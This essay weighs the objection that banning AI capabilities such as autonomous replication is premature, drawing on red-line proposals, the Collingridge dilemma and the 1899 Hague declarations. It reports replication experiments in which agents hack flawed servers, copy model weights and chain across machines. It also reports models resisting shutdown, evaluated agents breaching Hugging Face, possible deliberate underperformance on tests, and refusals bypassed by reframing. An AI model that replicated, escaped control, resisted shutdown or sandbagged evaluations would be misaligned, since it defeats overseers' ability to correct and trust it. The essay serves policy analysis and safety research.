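# The objection that it is too early to ban AI capabilities that do not yet exist

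## The proposed bans and the objection that they come too soon

An AI red line is an internationally agreed ban on a use of AI, or an action by an AI system, that states consider unacceptable in all circumstances. Scientists, campaign groups and senior United Nations officials have called for such bans since 2024. Some of what they want to ban already happens, such as fraudsters using AI to impersonate people. They also want to ban abilities that no system had clearly shown when the proposals appeared, such as autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines and runs there without human approval.

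The prematurity objection is that governments should not ban an AI capability before it exists and before anyone understands it. Most people who raise this objection accept that AI could do harm, but they think a rule written now will probably target the wrong thing and then stay in force.

The dispute over banning technologies early is older than computing. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers first flew, delegates at The Hague voted to prohibit dropping bombs from balloons. Governments have since written early rules for laser weapons and for research on human embryos.

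### What a red line forbids

Most safety regulation lets a company, such as a drug maker or an airline, go ahead once it has reduced the danger to a level the regulator accepts. A red line bans an activity even if a company could reduce the danger to that level. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on modeling AI risks, traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition regardless of mitigation.

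AI policy mixes the two approaches. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a risk as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in 2025, count that promise as a precedent. Strictly speaking, the promise is a rule for managing risk, since a company may proceed if it adds enough safeguards.

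A ban can target a use, a behaviour or a capability, and each kind of ban needs different evidence. For example, a rule that no state may hand a nuclear launch decision to an AI system bans a use. It binds governments and officers, and an inspector would check compliance by looking at how a military makes decisions. The rule means the same thing however capable the software becomes, and the United States and China agreed on its substance in 2024.

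A ban on a behaviour applies to the people who design the system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation as an example. Someone who directs a system to mimic another person's voice breaks a rule on use. A rule on behaviour requires that the system never claim to be human, no matter who tells it to or how cleverly they try to get round its safeguards. To check this, testers have to observe what the system does across many prompts, including hostile ones.

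A ban on a capability applies at an even earlier stage. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. A system that could copy itself without them would break this rule even if it had never done so. Testers must therefore establish what the system might do under the right conditions, and a failed attempt in the laboratory does not prove that it lacks the ability.

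The Global Call's organisers sort their examples into uses and behaviours only, but they explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes a capability. The distinction matters because the prematurity objection has far more force against a ban on capabilities. A drafter can usually support a ban on a use by pointing to people who do the thing or plan to, but has to describe an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated from forecasts and small experiments. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate on red lines now focuses largely on capabilities, with developers having to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability.

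### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

The 2024 proposal, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, generally known as the Beijing statement, came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading researchers from China and the West. Besides replication and self-improvement, its signatories wanted to rule out AI systems that act to "unduly increase" their own power and influence, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of this.

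The meaning of those sentences depends heavily on words such as "unduly" and "substantially". The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings as the technology changed. They also asked researchers to turn the lines into workable tests before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. They wanted governments to take a more modest step immediately, which was to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability so that officials could see what was under development in their own countries.

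Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the start. The campaign has since counted over 300 individual signatories, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the bans would bind.

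The text they signed runs to four short paragraphs and makes one request, that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and give it "robust enforcement mechanisms". It names no red lines. Ten examples appear separately, in the organisers' answers to common questions, with a warning that those answers may not capture every signatory's views. Six of the ten concern uses:

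- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI
- deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing an AI system off as a human being
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children
- persuasion beyond expert human level, turned on whole populations

The other four are listed under behaviours. They cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can cripple critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

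The organisers endorse none of the ten. They write that exact definitions will have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This has a political advantage, since people who disagree about a definition can still sign a principle. A Nobel laureate in economics and the chief scientist of an AI company have both signed the Call, for example, though they might not accept the same sentence about replication. Leaving the definitions open also protects the campaign from the charge of having fixed them too early, but nobody can judge whether a ban comes too soon until there is a text to examine.

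The deadline is also less demanding than it sounds. By the end of 2026, the campaign's timetable calls for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening them. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and found the same six areas of concern at each. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits in September 2026. But on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still telling the Security Council that states needed to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he asked for a multilateral framework "by next year"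 at a summit in Barbados.

### Three claims inside one objection

People who call such bans premature usually make some combination of three claims: that the harm is speculative, that nobody can yet correctly define what to ban, and that a mistaken ban would lose benefits and be hard to lift. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and each depends on different evidence.

Yann LeCun made the best-known version of the claim about speculative harm in an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, which Today in the Markets reproduces. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could match even a cat at learning. He said regulating the leading models of the day would be like regulating the jet airline industry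 in 1925.

Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* argued that LeCun had picked an easy target, since biased and misleading AI output was already doing damage. That is fair, but it does not answer his argument about replication or self-improvement, where the harm did lie in the future. Later developments have weakened his case more, because it rested on what systems could do in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reports that AI systems have shown expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. It also reports laboratory cases of AI systems violating their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

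*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a National University of Singapore article by two people who worked with an earlier UN advisory body on AI, goes further and says, "The risks are no longer speculative." This is too strong as a general claim. Misconduct by AI systems in a laboratory makes a harm plausible but doesn't show that it will occur at scale outside, and good evidence about cyberattacks is not evidence about self-replication. The claim therefore has to be judged separately for each capability.

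LeCun's comparison with aircraft also includes the claim about definitions. On another occasion, 21st Century Chronicle reports, he asked how anybody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, when there were no turbojets. Engineers made them safe later, once they had engines to work on. Aviation's record supports him that safety came after the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts a passenger's chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per departure in the United States or Canada in 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million for American and European passengers in recent years. The paper credits regulators, who tightened the rules over time.

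That method needs accidents that people can survive and study. After every air crash, the authorities could still ground the fleet. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said he signed the Global Call because, with AI, "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Much of the disagreement between LeCun and the campaigners is about whether Harari is right.

Legal scholars hold a milder version of the claim about definitions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) summarizes the position of Matthijs Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, who rejects the idea that AI's future is too speculative to govern. Maas still distrusts bans on AI techniques, because one technique can serve good and bad ends, and he thinks red lines raise the problem of how to specify the harm. The paper adds a warning from early computer law. Read literally, the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of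 1984 exposed people to jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

Campaigners concede much of this. The article on the OECD's site asks whether a ban on AI systems seeking power would cover a persuasive answer, or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task set by the user. One definition it suggests is any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which would seem to include installing a better calculator. The article treats replication as easier to define, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Its method is to mark out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them.

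An AI ability such as self-replication develops gradually, and no natural point separates a harmless partial success from a dangerous one. Defenders of red lines reply that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Nuclear regulators, for example, set a tolerable failure rate and hold operators to it, even though that rate isn't a natural boundary between safe and unsafe.

The claim about lost benefits has the most political support. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," LeCun told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused those who wanted regulation of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established firms from competitors. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Eguiluz and colleagues quote, cautions against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early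 stage". As a precedent, Chesterman cites the United States falling behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium. Writers who favour limits accept part of the point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) grants that broad restrictions would forgo benefits, and says that most proposals for them therefore envisage an end to the agreement.

The harm a mistaken ban would do depends mostly on its breadth. A rule that keeps AI away from nuclear launch decisions would not delay any medicines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is at the other extreme. It proposes a draft treaty whose parties would renounce superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it. It justifies the wider prohibition on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, the same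 uncertainty that critics cite as a reason to wait. If the paper is wrong about the danger, the loss could be enormous, and LeCun's complaint about research applies to its treaty much more than to most of the Global Call's examples.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Both camps are arguing over a problem that the British historian of science David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as Eguiluz and colleagues quote him. By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

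*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology's effects become known late. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people build them into products, use them on a large scale and make them part of social and economic life. The same process causes entrenchment, the growth of investment, users and habits that makes a technology hard to give up. So the widespread use that produces the evidence also uses up society's chance to act on it.

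Each side in the AI debate can cite one half of this dilemma. LeCun's comparison to jet airliners in 1925 illustrates how little is known early on, while the Global Call's signatories worry about losing control later and want governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Neither point alone shows whether a particular ban is well or badly timed. Together they imply that the people drafting a ban will never have full knowledge and full power at the same time, and that waiting for such a moment also has disadvantages.

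Collingridge still thought control was possible. He argued that people who decide about a new technology do so under ignorance. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows the possible outcomes and their odds, and can work out which bet has the highest expected gain. The planner of a new technology does not know the odds, and may not even know all the possible outcomes, so cannot make this calculation. Collingridge therefore advised societies to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, a property he called corrigibility.

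Applied to AI, that advice doesn't clearly favor either side. It counts against a treaty with no procedure for amendment, and also against a product that businesses and armies adopt so quickly that no government dares withdraw it. It might count most heavily against a system that had copied itself onto thousands of machines beyond anyone's control, because there might be nobody able to recall it, whereas the parties to a bad treaty can at least meet again. This supports early bans to prevent the few harms that nobody could reverse, but the case is weaker for everything else. Even for those few harms the argument has a limit, because repealing an overbroad rule later does not help a patient who died waiting for a treatment it delayed.

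### Three replies and the evidence dilemma

Supporters of early bans have three replies to the objection. The first is that governments should act before a capability becomes entrenched, while few firms, armies or users have built anything on it. The second appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm, though its legal status is disputed. The third is that bans should include a scheduled meeting of the parties or an expiry date, so that a mistaken rule can be corrected.

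Review works only if better evidence arrives in time, and the UN's scientific panel doubted that it would. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide how to govern AI, yet "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to act on it. Collingridge described a similar problem, but he attributed it to the way a technology embeds itself, while the panel attributes it to research on AI's effects lagging behind AI development. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

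The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had both signed the Global Call. The other members come from every region, including China, Russia and the United States. They broadly agreed with the report but did not each endorse every point.

It gives several reasons why evidence lags. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Many standard tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose. Because of this last problem, critics who want to wait for proof cannot assume that it will become more reliable with time. The problem also affects campaigners for a ban, who need the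 same unreliable tests to enforce it.

The panel nevertheless called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to harder tests in realistic environments, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continuous measurement of how systems behave with real users and tasks after release. A preventive ban applies before anyone has deployed the forbidden capability, so evidence from after release would not be available.

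## Autonomous replication: a ban proposed before the capability was shown

The Beijing signatories proposed a ban on self-copying AI in March 2024. Nine months later, a Chinese university team announced what it called the first demonstration that existing systems could copy themselves, and other researchers have measured the ability since. Replication is a useful test of the objection that such bans come too early, because readers can now compare the proposed ban with evidence its drafters did not have.

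A working copy of an AI system needs the model's weights and a harness. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they can fill more than 100 gigabytes. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into commands on a computer and feeds back the results. Both have to run on a machine with a powerful graphics processor. To spread without human help, a system would have to find such a machine, get into it, move the files, start the copy and keep it running after the machine's owner noticed. Researchers have tested some of these steps and done the others themselves, and much of the disagreement about their results concerns the untested steps.

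### The Fudan experiments

The first claim came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built one AI system on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using versions with about 70 billion parameters. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers gave each system a command line, told it to create a running copy of itself on the same device, and left it alone. They counted a trial as a success if the copy ran independently of the original and worked the same way. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five.

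Neither system refused in any trial. With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 25% and 75%. Some failures were basic. In one, the system ended the run by shutting down its own model server while trying to clear a possible conflict between programs.

The researchers concluded that both systems had crossed the red line. Critics on AI safety forums answered that the systems had done little more than copy files, start programs and check for errors, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. They also pointed out that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stricter standard, which also requires a system to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power. The Fudan systems did not have to pay for or break into anything. In most trials the copy ran alongside the original on the researchers' own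 isolated server.

The critics were right that the test was narrow, but it still raised doubts about the leading companies' testing. OpenAI and Google had reported that their models, which were more capable than the ones Fudan tested, could complete only a few of the steps in replication. The Fudan team suspected that the companies had not drawn out everything their models could do, and released its harness so that others could check.

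A few months later Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 systems. Each copy now had to run on the same physical server but in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like another machine. The system had to log in to obtain the container, but the researchers supplied the credentials. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to notice the gaps. By the paper's main count, 11 of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, though one passage refers to nine. The two best succeeded seven times out of ten. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

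The 2025 paper's most important finding for anyone drafting a ban is that success at replication rose with the model's score on a general benchmark (the correlation coefficient was 0.69). Language and coding scores tracked success most closely, and no system succeeded if its model scored below 39. The harness was general-purpose, with nothing designed for replication. This suggests that replication isn't a separate skill that a developer could leave out, because a model that is good enough at installing software and running commands can probably install a copy of itself.

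### Testing the parts

The Fudan team skipped the steps that would be hardest outside a laboratory. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI, covered more of them in *RepliBench* (2025). The institute divided replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights from a guarded environment, installing a model on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and holding on to a machine while evading human control. It wrote 20 families of tasks to measure these abilities, and simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it could.

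Seven leading models took the tests. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions. Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable computer from a cloud provider. They all failed an identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get model weights past realistic defences. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication, though scores were rising with each release.

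It treated failure on the component tasks as some reassurance, since a model that cannot do them probably cannot replicate. Success on every component would not prove that a model can replicate, because a real attempt would have to complete all of them in sequence. Failure is not conclusive either, because some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. A tester who looked only at the scores could mistake unwillingness for inability.

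### Palisade's end-to-end test

In May 2026 the security research group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested hacking and self-replication together. The researchers set up servers that each had one deliberate security flaw, and gave an agent a single prompt that named its target. Without human help, the agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, install a model and harness there, and get the copy to answer requests.

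Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models went from 0 of 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 of 36 (33%) for GPT-5.4. The older and newer models took the same test, so their rates are comparable. They are not directly comparable with the Fudan rates, because the Fudan systems did not have to break in.

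The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Opus 4.6 refused 4 times in 40 and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times in 82. Counting refusals as failures lowers their success rates to about 72% and 15%. These lower rates are a better measure of what a system will do, but leaving refusals out, as Air and colleagues did, better measures what it can do, because they found that people could get round some refusals by presenting the task differently.

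Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. Both models broke in easily, so the rise from 6% to 81% mostly reflects progress in moving very large files and setting up software. Those skills should carry over to other machines. The test gives much less information about whether an agent could break into a machine that someone had tried to defend.

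The 81% figure is for installing another model, not for self-replication. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, instead. Only the open-weight models copied themselves. The best of these, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and a larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%).

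The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B began on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the run. Over many runs, however, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third, where it faced different flaws.

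Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers lacked a company's usual layers of defence, and that each one stored login details where a real server rarely would. The agent also had the name of its target. Few computers on the internet have the graphics processors these models need, and the researchers think the main obstacle in practice would probably be finding one that is both reachable and vulnerable.

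Palisade also built a public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. It takes the measured speeds and success rates, assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and projects 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus. The researchers call this an upper limit. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about supply, which they did not test.

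### Whether the capability now exists

Outside specialists were cautious about the Palisade work. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, who compared the experiment to a series of fairly standard computer intrusions. The specialists said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Watkins thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the speed of improvement was new.

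Their point about size is strong for the largest models but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which matched GPT-5.4 in the test and runs on a single processor that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Air and colleagues add that a copy could run only on machines that people use for AI work, where large transfers are routine. Watkins himself accepted that the ability was no longer purely theoretical, though he worried more about criminals using such agents than about an agent acting for itself.

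*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about its first thematic brief, reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the release, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that halting the incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control.

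One reservation about the Palisade test is that its target was a server with a planted flaw. The breach partly resolves this because Hugging Face is a real company. But the panel also concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so the incident is poor evidence that agents can defeat good defences. It is also no evidence of replication, since the panel's press release does not mention any agent that copied its weights or kept itself running on outside machines.

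Whether the capability exists therefore depends on which steps count. By December 2024, fairly weak models could install a copy of themselves on a machine they already had access to. By May 2026, some could break into a poorly protected machine and install a copy there. None of these experiments shows a system that finds its own targets, gets past real defences and survives the owners' attempts to remove it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, conceded in a forum comment that one paper had shown replication was possible in principle, but that current systems were still not capable enough to do it "at full scale on the internet".

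The campaign's organisers had cited a forecast that they credit to Google DeepMind's safety evaluations in 2024. Experts expected that AI might be able to replicate and proliferate on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. The Fudan results did not fulfil this forecast early, because it includes spreading on the internet. Palisade's chain of four machines came about half a year after the earliest date and before the median, which fits the forecast reasonably well without confirming it. The median is a problem for anyone who would rather wait, because even on the campaign's timetable governments would only be opening negotiations at the end of 2026. If the median is right, AI would gain the full ability while those negotiations were still under way.

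### Two wordings and four cases

The evidence has made it harder to claim that the harm from replication is speculative. The claim that nobody can define what to ban can be tested separately against two texts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives as an example a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The Beijing statement from IDAIS rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The cases below concern only copying, because self-improvement raises problems of its own.

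The words "and assistance" make the Beijing text stricter than the Global Call's example, which requires only permission. On the plainest reading, the Beijing text also requires a person to take part in the work. Neither text specifies whose permission counts, or whether permission given once can cover many copies.

| Case | Global Call wording | Beijing wording |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies of a model as demand rises | Allowed, if the operator's settings count as authorisation | Banned, unless setting up the service counts as assistance |
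| A person tells a model to copy itself, and it does | The act is allowed, but the ability is probably banned | Banned, because nobody assisted |
| A model could copy itself but never has | Banned | Banned |
| An agent installs another model's weights | Not covered | Covered only if this creates a new system of similar ability |

Cloud services routinely start more copies of a model when many people are using it and shut them down later. An operator sets the rules in advance, and nobody approves each copy. A drafter could fix the Global Call wording by adding that these rules count as authorisation. The Beijing wording is harder to fix. If an "AI system" includes the hosting software around the model, the system copies itself without human help, so the statement, read literally, forbids an everyday practice, which its signatories presumably did not intend. A defender could reply that the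 hosting software does the copying, not the model, but then a developer could escape the ban by putting the copying in a separate program.

In the Fudan experiments, a person told each system to copy itself. Under the Beijing wording, the researchers had grounds to claim that their systems had crossed the line, because the systems received approval but no assistance. Under the Global Call wording, the copying was authorised, so the question is whether the same systems could have done it without authorisation. They almost certainly could, because the commands work with or without permission. Read this way, the ban would cover every model that can competently install software, including models that companies use to maintain their own servers.

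The same phrase is too permissive when the person giving the order is a criminal. Someone who tells an agent to break into strangers' computers and install itself there has given it explicit human authorisation, so a lawyer could argue that the act was authorised, though the system's ability might still breach the ban. Watkins thought deliberate misuse was the more realistic danger, and Air and colleagues also think that an agent acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers. To cover misuse clearly, a rule would have to require permission from the owner of the machine that receives the copy.

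The Global Call wording, like the Beijing one, forbids a model that could copy itself, even if it never has. The risk of irreversible spread is a good reason not to wait for the first copy. But the ban would also outlaw models already in circulation. The Fudan team found the ability in open-weight models and thought some might have had it as early as June 2024. Developers around the world have downloaded these models, and no treaty could get them back.

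It is also hard to show that a model cannot replicate itself. The Beijing signatories would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. But the difference between the companies' tests and the Fudan tests suggests that results depend on the harness. A developer could report in good faith that its model cannot replicate, and a university with a better harness could show the opposite a month later.

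The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the line as a limit on behaviour, under which systems must not engage in "unauthorized self-replication". Systems could still have the ability to replicate, and inspectors would check whether they copy themselves when nobody has asked them to. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, although its measure of the ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a group of machines. How well a rule on behaviour works therefore depends on how well inspectors guess which situations will trigger the behaviour.

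In the Palisade test, Claude and GPT installed another model's weights. The Global Call wording does not cover this, since the agent did not replicate itself. The Beijing text might cover it through the clause on new systems, but putting an existing model on a second machine hardly creates a new system, and the installed model was not of similar ability either, at least on the Palisade task, where Opus 4.6 succeeded four times as often. For someone whose server now hosts an unwanted AI agent, it makes little difference whether the agent copied itself there or another model installed it. Air and colleagues mention installing a different model as one way a powerful system might avoid the cost of running its own weights.

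The gap also affects testing. Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested their models by having them install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from another company. An inspector who used those tests to enforce the Global Call wording would be measuring something the wording does not prohibit.

A narrower rule could avoid several of these errors. It would forbid an AI system to install itself, or any other model that can act as an agent, on a computer without the owner's permission. Cloud scaling and ordinary maintenance would be lawful, but a system that followed a criminal's instructions would still break the rule. A serious weakness is that the rule would apply only once a system had started to spread. Many countries already punish people who direct computer break-ins, so the rule would add most where no person had directed the agent. In those cases it would need to place a duty on the developer.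 Drafters could also make legality depend on purpose, as they did for chemical weapons, but the same commands work equally well for a system administrator and an attacker.

### The argument over clear lines

Soon after the Global Call appeared, Segerie discussed this problem with a critic, whom he addressed as habryka. The critic argued that a red line should have an identifiable trigger, followed by drastic action, and that almost none of the campaign's examples had one. On replication, he said that models simply kept getting better at the relevant benchmarks and that he saw no "schelling threshold", a point that people would settle on without negotiating. To show how loose the format was, he invented red lines of his own, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial share of the population, and said he could not clearly distinguish them from the campaign's.

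Segerie conceded more than the campaign did in its public material. He said the organisers had left specific lines out of the statement partly because the core team was unsure of the wording, and that he had judged some versions worse than nothing. In another comment he described existing red lines in general as largely vague and "not yet implementable". He argued, as other defenders of red lines do, that governments could set an arbitrary threshold and enforce it even without a natural one.

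The critic's account of the benchmarks fits the replication evidence well. Between the Fudan test and the Palisade test, success rates rose, the tasks became harder, and researchers did fewer of the steps themselves, but there was no date on which a system went from unable to able. This is a reason not to expect a natural line, but it does not refute Segerie's position. A regulator could choose a figure, such as success in one out of ten runs on a specified end-to-end test, and accept that a model just below it would be nearly as dangerous as one just above.

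Company practice gives the campaign less support on replication than its organisers suggest. They write that companies have started to implement red lines on behaviour through their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues trace how two of those frameworks have treated replication. Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and the 2026 version removed it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both companies relaxed their rules while the measured ability was rising.

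*Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a forum post from early 2026, describes this as the usual pattern. It argues that people expected everyone to notice when a capability appeared and something to change, but when the capability arrived, people began to dispute definitions instead. Its example is the forum debate about the Fudan paper. It also claims that AI is now far past the replication line, citing Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated evaluations of autonomy. That evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because tests that a model has saturated can no longer rule an ability out but do not demonstrate replication.

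The writer Karl von Wendt, one of the people the post criticised, replied that the failure to agree on lines so far did not prove that lines were useless. He wanted them to govern developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use in training and which safety tests they must run. Such lines would avoid the problem with the word "itself", since an inspector would not need to decide what counts as a copy. The post's author answered that every line people draw and then ignore weakens the next.

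Segerie proposed keeping the exact threshold out of the treaty and having a technical body set and revise it as the science and the risk models developed. The experiments suggest that the body would have to revise it often. In 2025 it might reasonably have adopted component tasks like those in RepliBench. By May 2026 it would have needed an end-to-end test against servers with realistic defences, and it would have had to decide whether an agent that installs someone else's model has replicated.

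## The Hague declarations of 1899: balloon bombing and poison gas shells

The evidence on AI replication goes back less than two years, but governments have a much longer record of banning weapons that did not yet work. In the summer of 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague on the initiative of the Russian emperor, Nicholas II, and banned bombs dropped from balloons and shells that spread poison gas. They also argued about whether they knew enough to vote.

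Nicholas wanted to slow an arms race. The Russian programme, reprinted in Scott's *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (1915), proposed that states give up new firearms, new explosives, stronger powders and submarine torpedo boats. The delegates refused almost all of it. Nine states voted to ban automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted, but six voted against and six abstained. Holls, an American delegate, reports in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that no great power except Russia would accept limits on inventions that made armies more efficient.

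The bans on balloon bombing and gas shells passed partly because no general expected to need either weapon. Free balloons drifted with the wind, and when Austria sent balloons carrying explosives against Venice in 1849, some blew back over the Austrian lines. The delegates also banned expanding bullets, which British forces already used, and only Britain and the United States voted against that ban.

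### Mahan's vote against the gas declaration

Only the United States voted against the ban on gas shells, although Britain made its support conditional on unanimity. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian of sea power, was responsible for the American vote, and the committee recorded his reasons.

Mahan pointed out that no gas shell was in practical use or had been adequately tested, so delegates would vote "in ignorance of the facts". He said that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them without scruple. Gas, he argued, might prove more merciful than the weapons the law allowed. He also thought it illogical to object to gassing men when everyone accepted torpedoing an ironclad at midnight and drowning four or five hundred. Once somebody had produced a working shell, "then, and not before, will men be able to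 vote intelligently on the subject", as Holls quotes him.

This closely resembles Yann LeCun's argument about turbojets, except that Mahan's objection was about the legal test, not whether the weapon was far-fetched. States had agreed at St Petersburg in 1868 that weapons should not needlessly add to the suffering of men who were already disabled. To apply that rule to gas, delegates had to compare the injury it caused with the injury needed to put a soldier out of action, which they could not do for a shell that nobody had fired. Mahan's suggestion that gas might be more humane is an early form of the argument about lost benefits.

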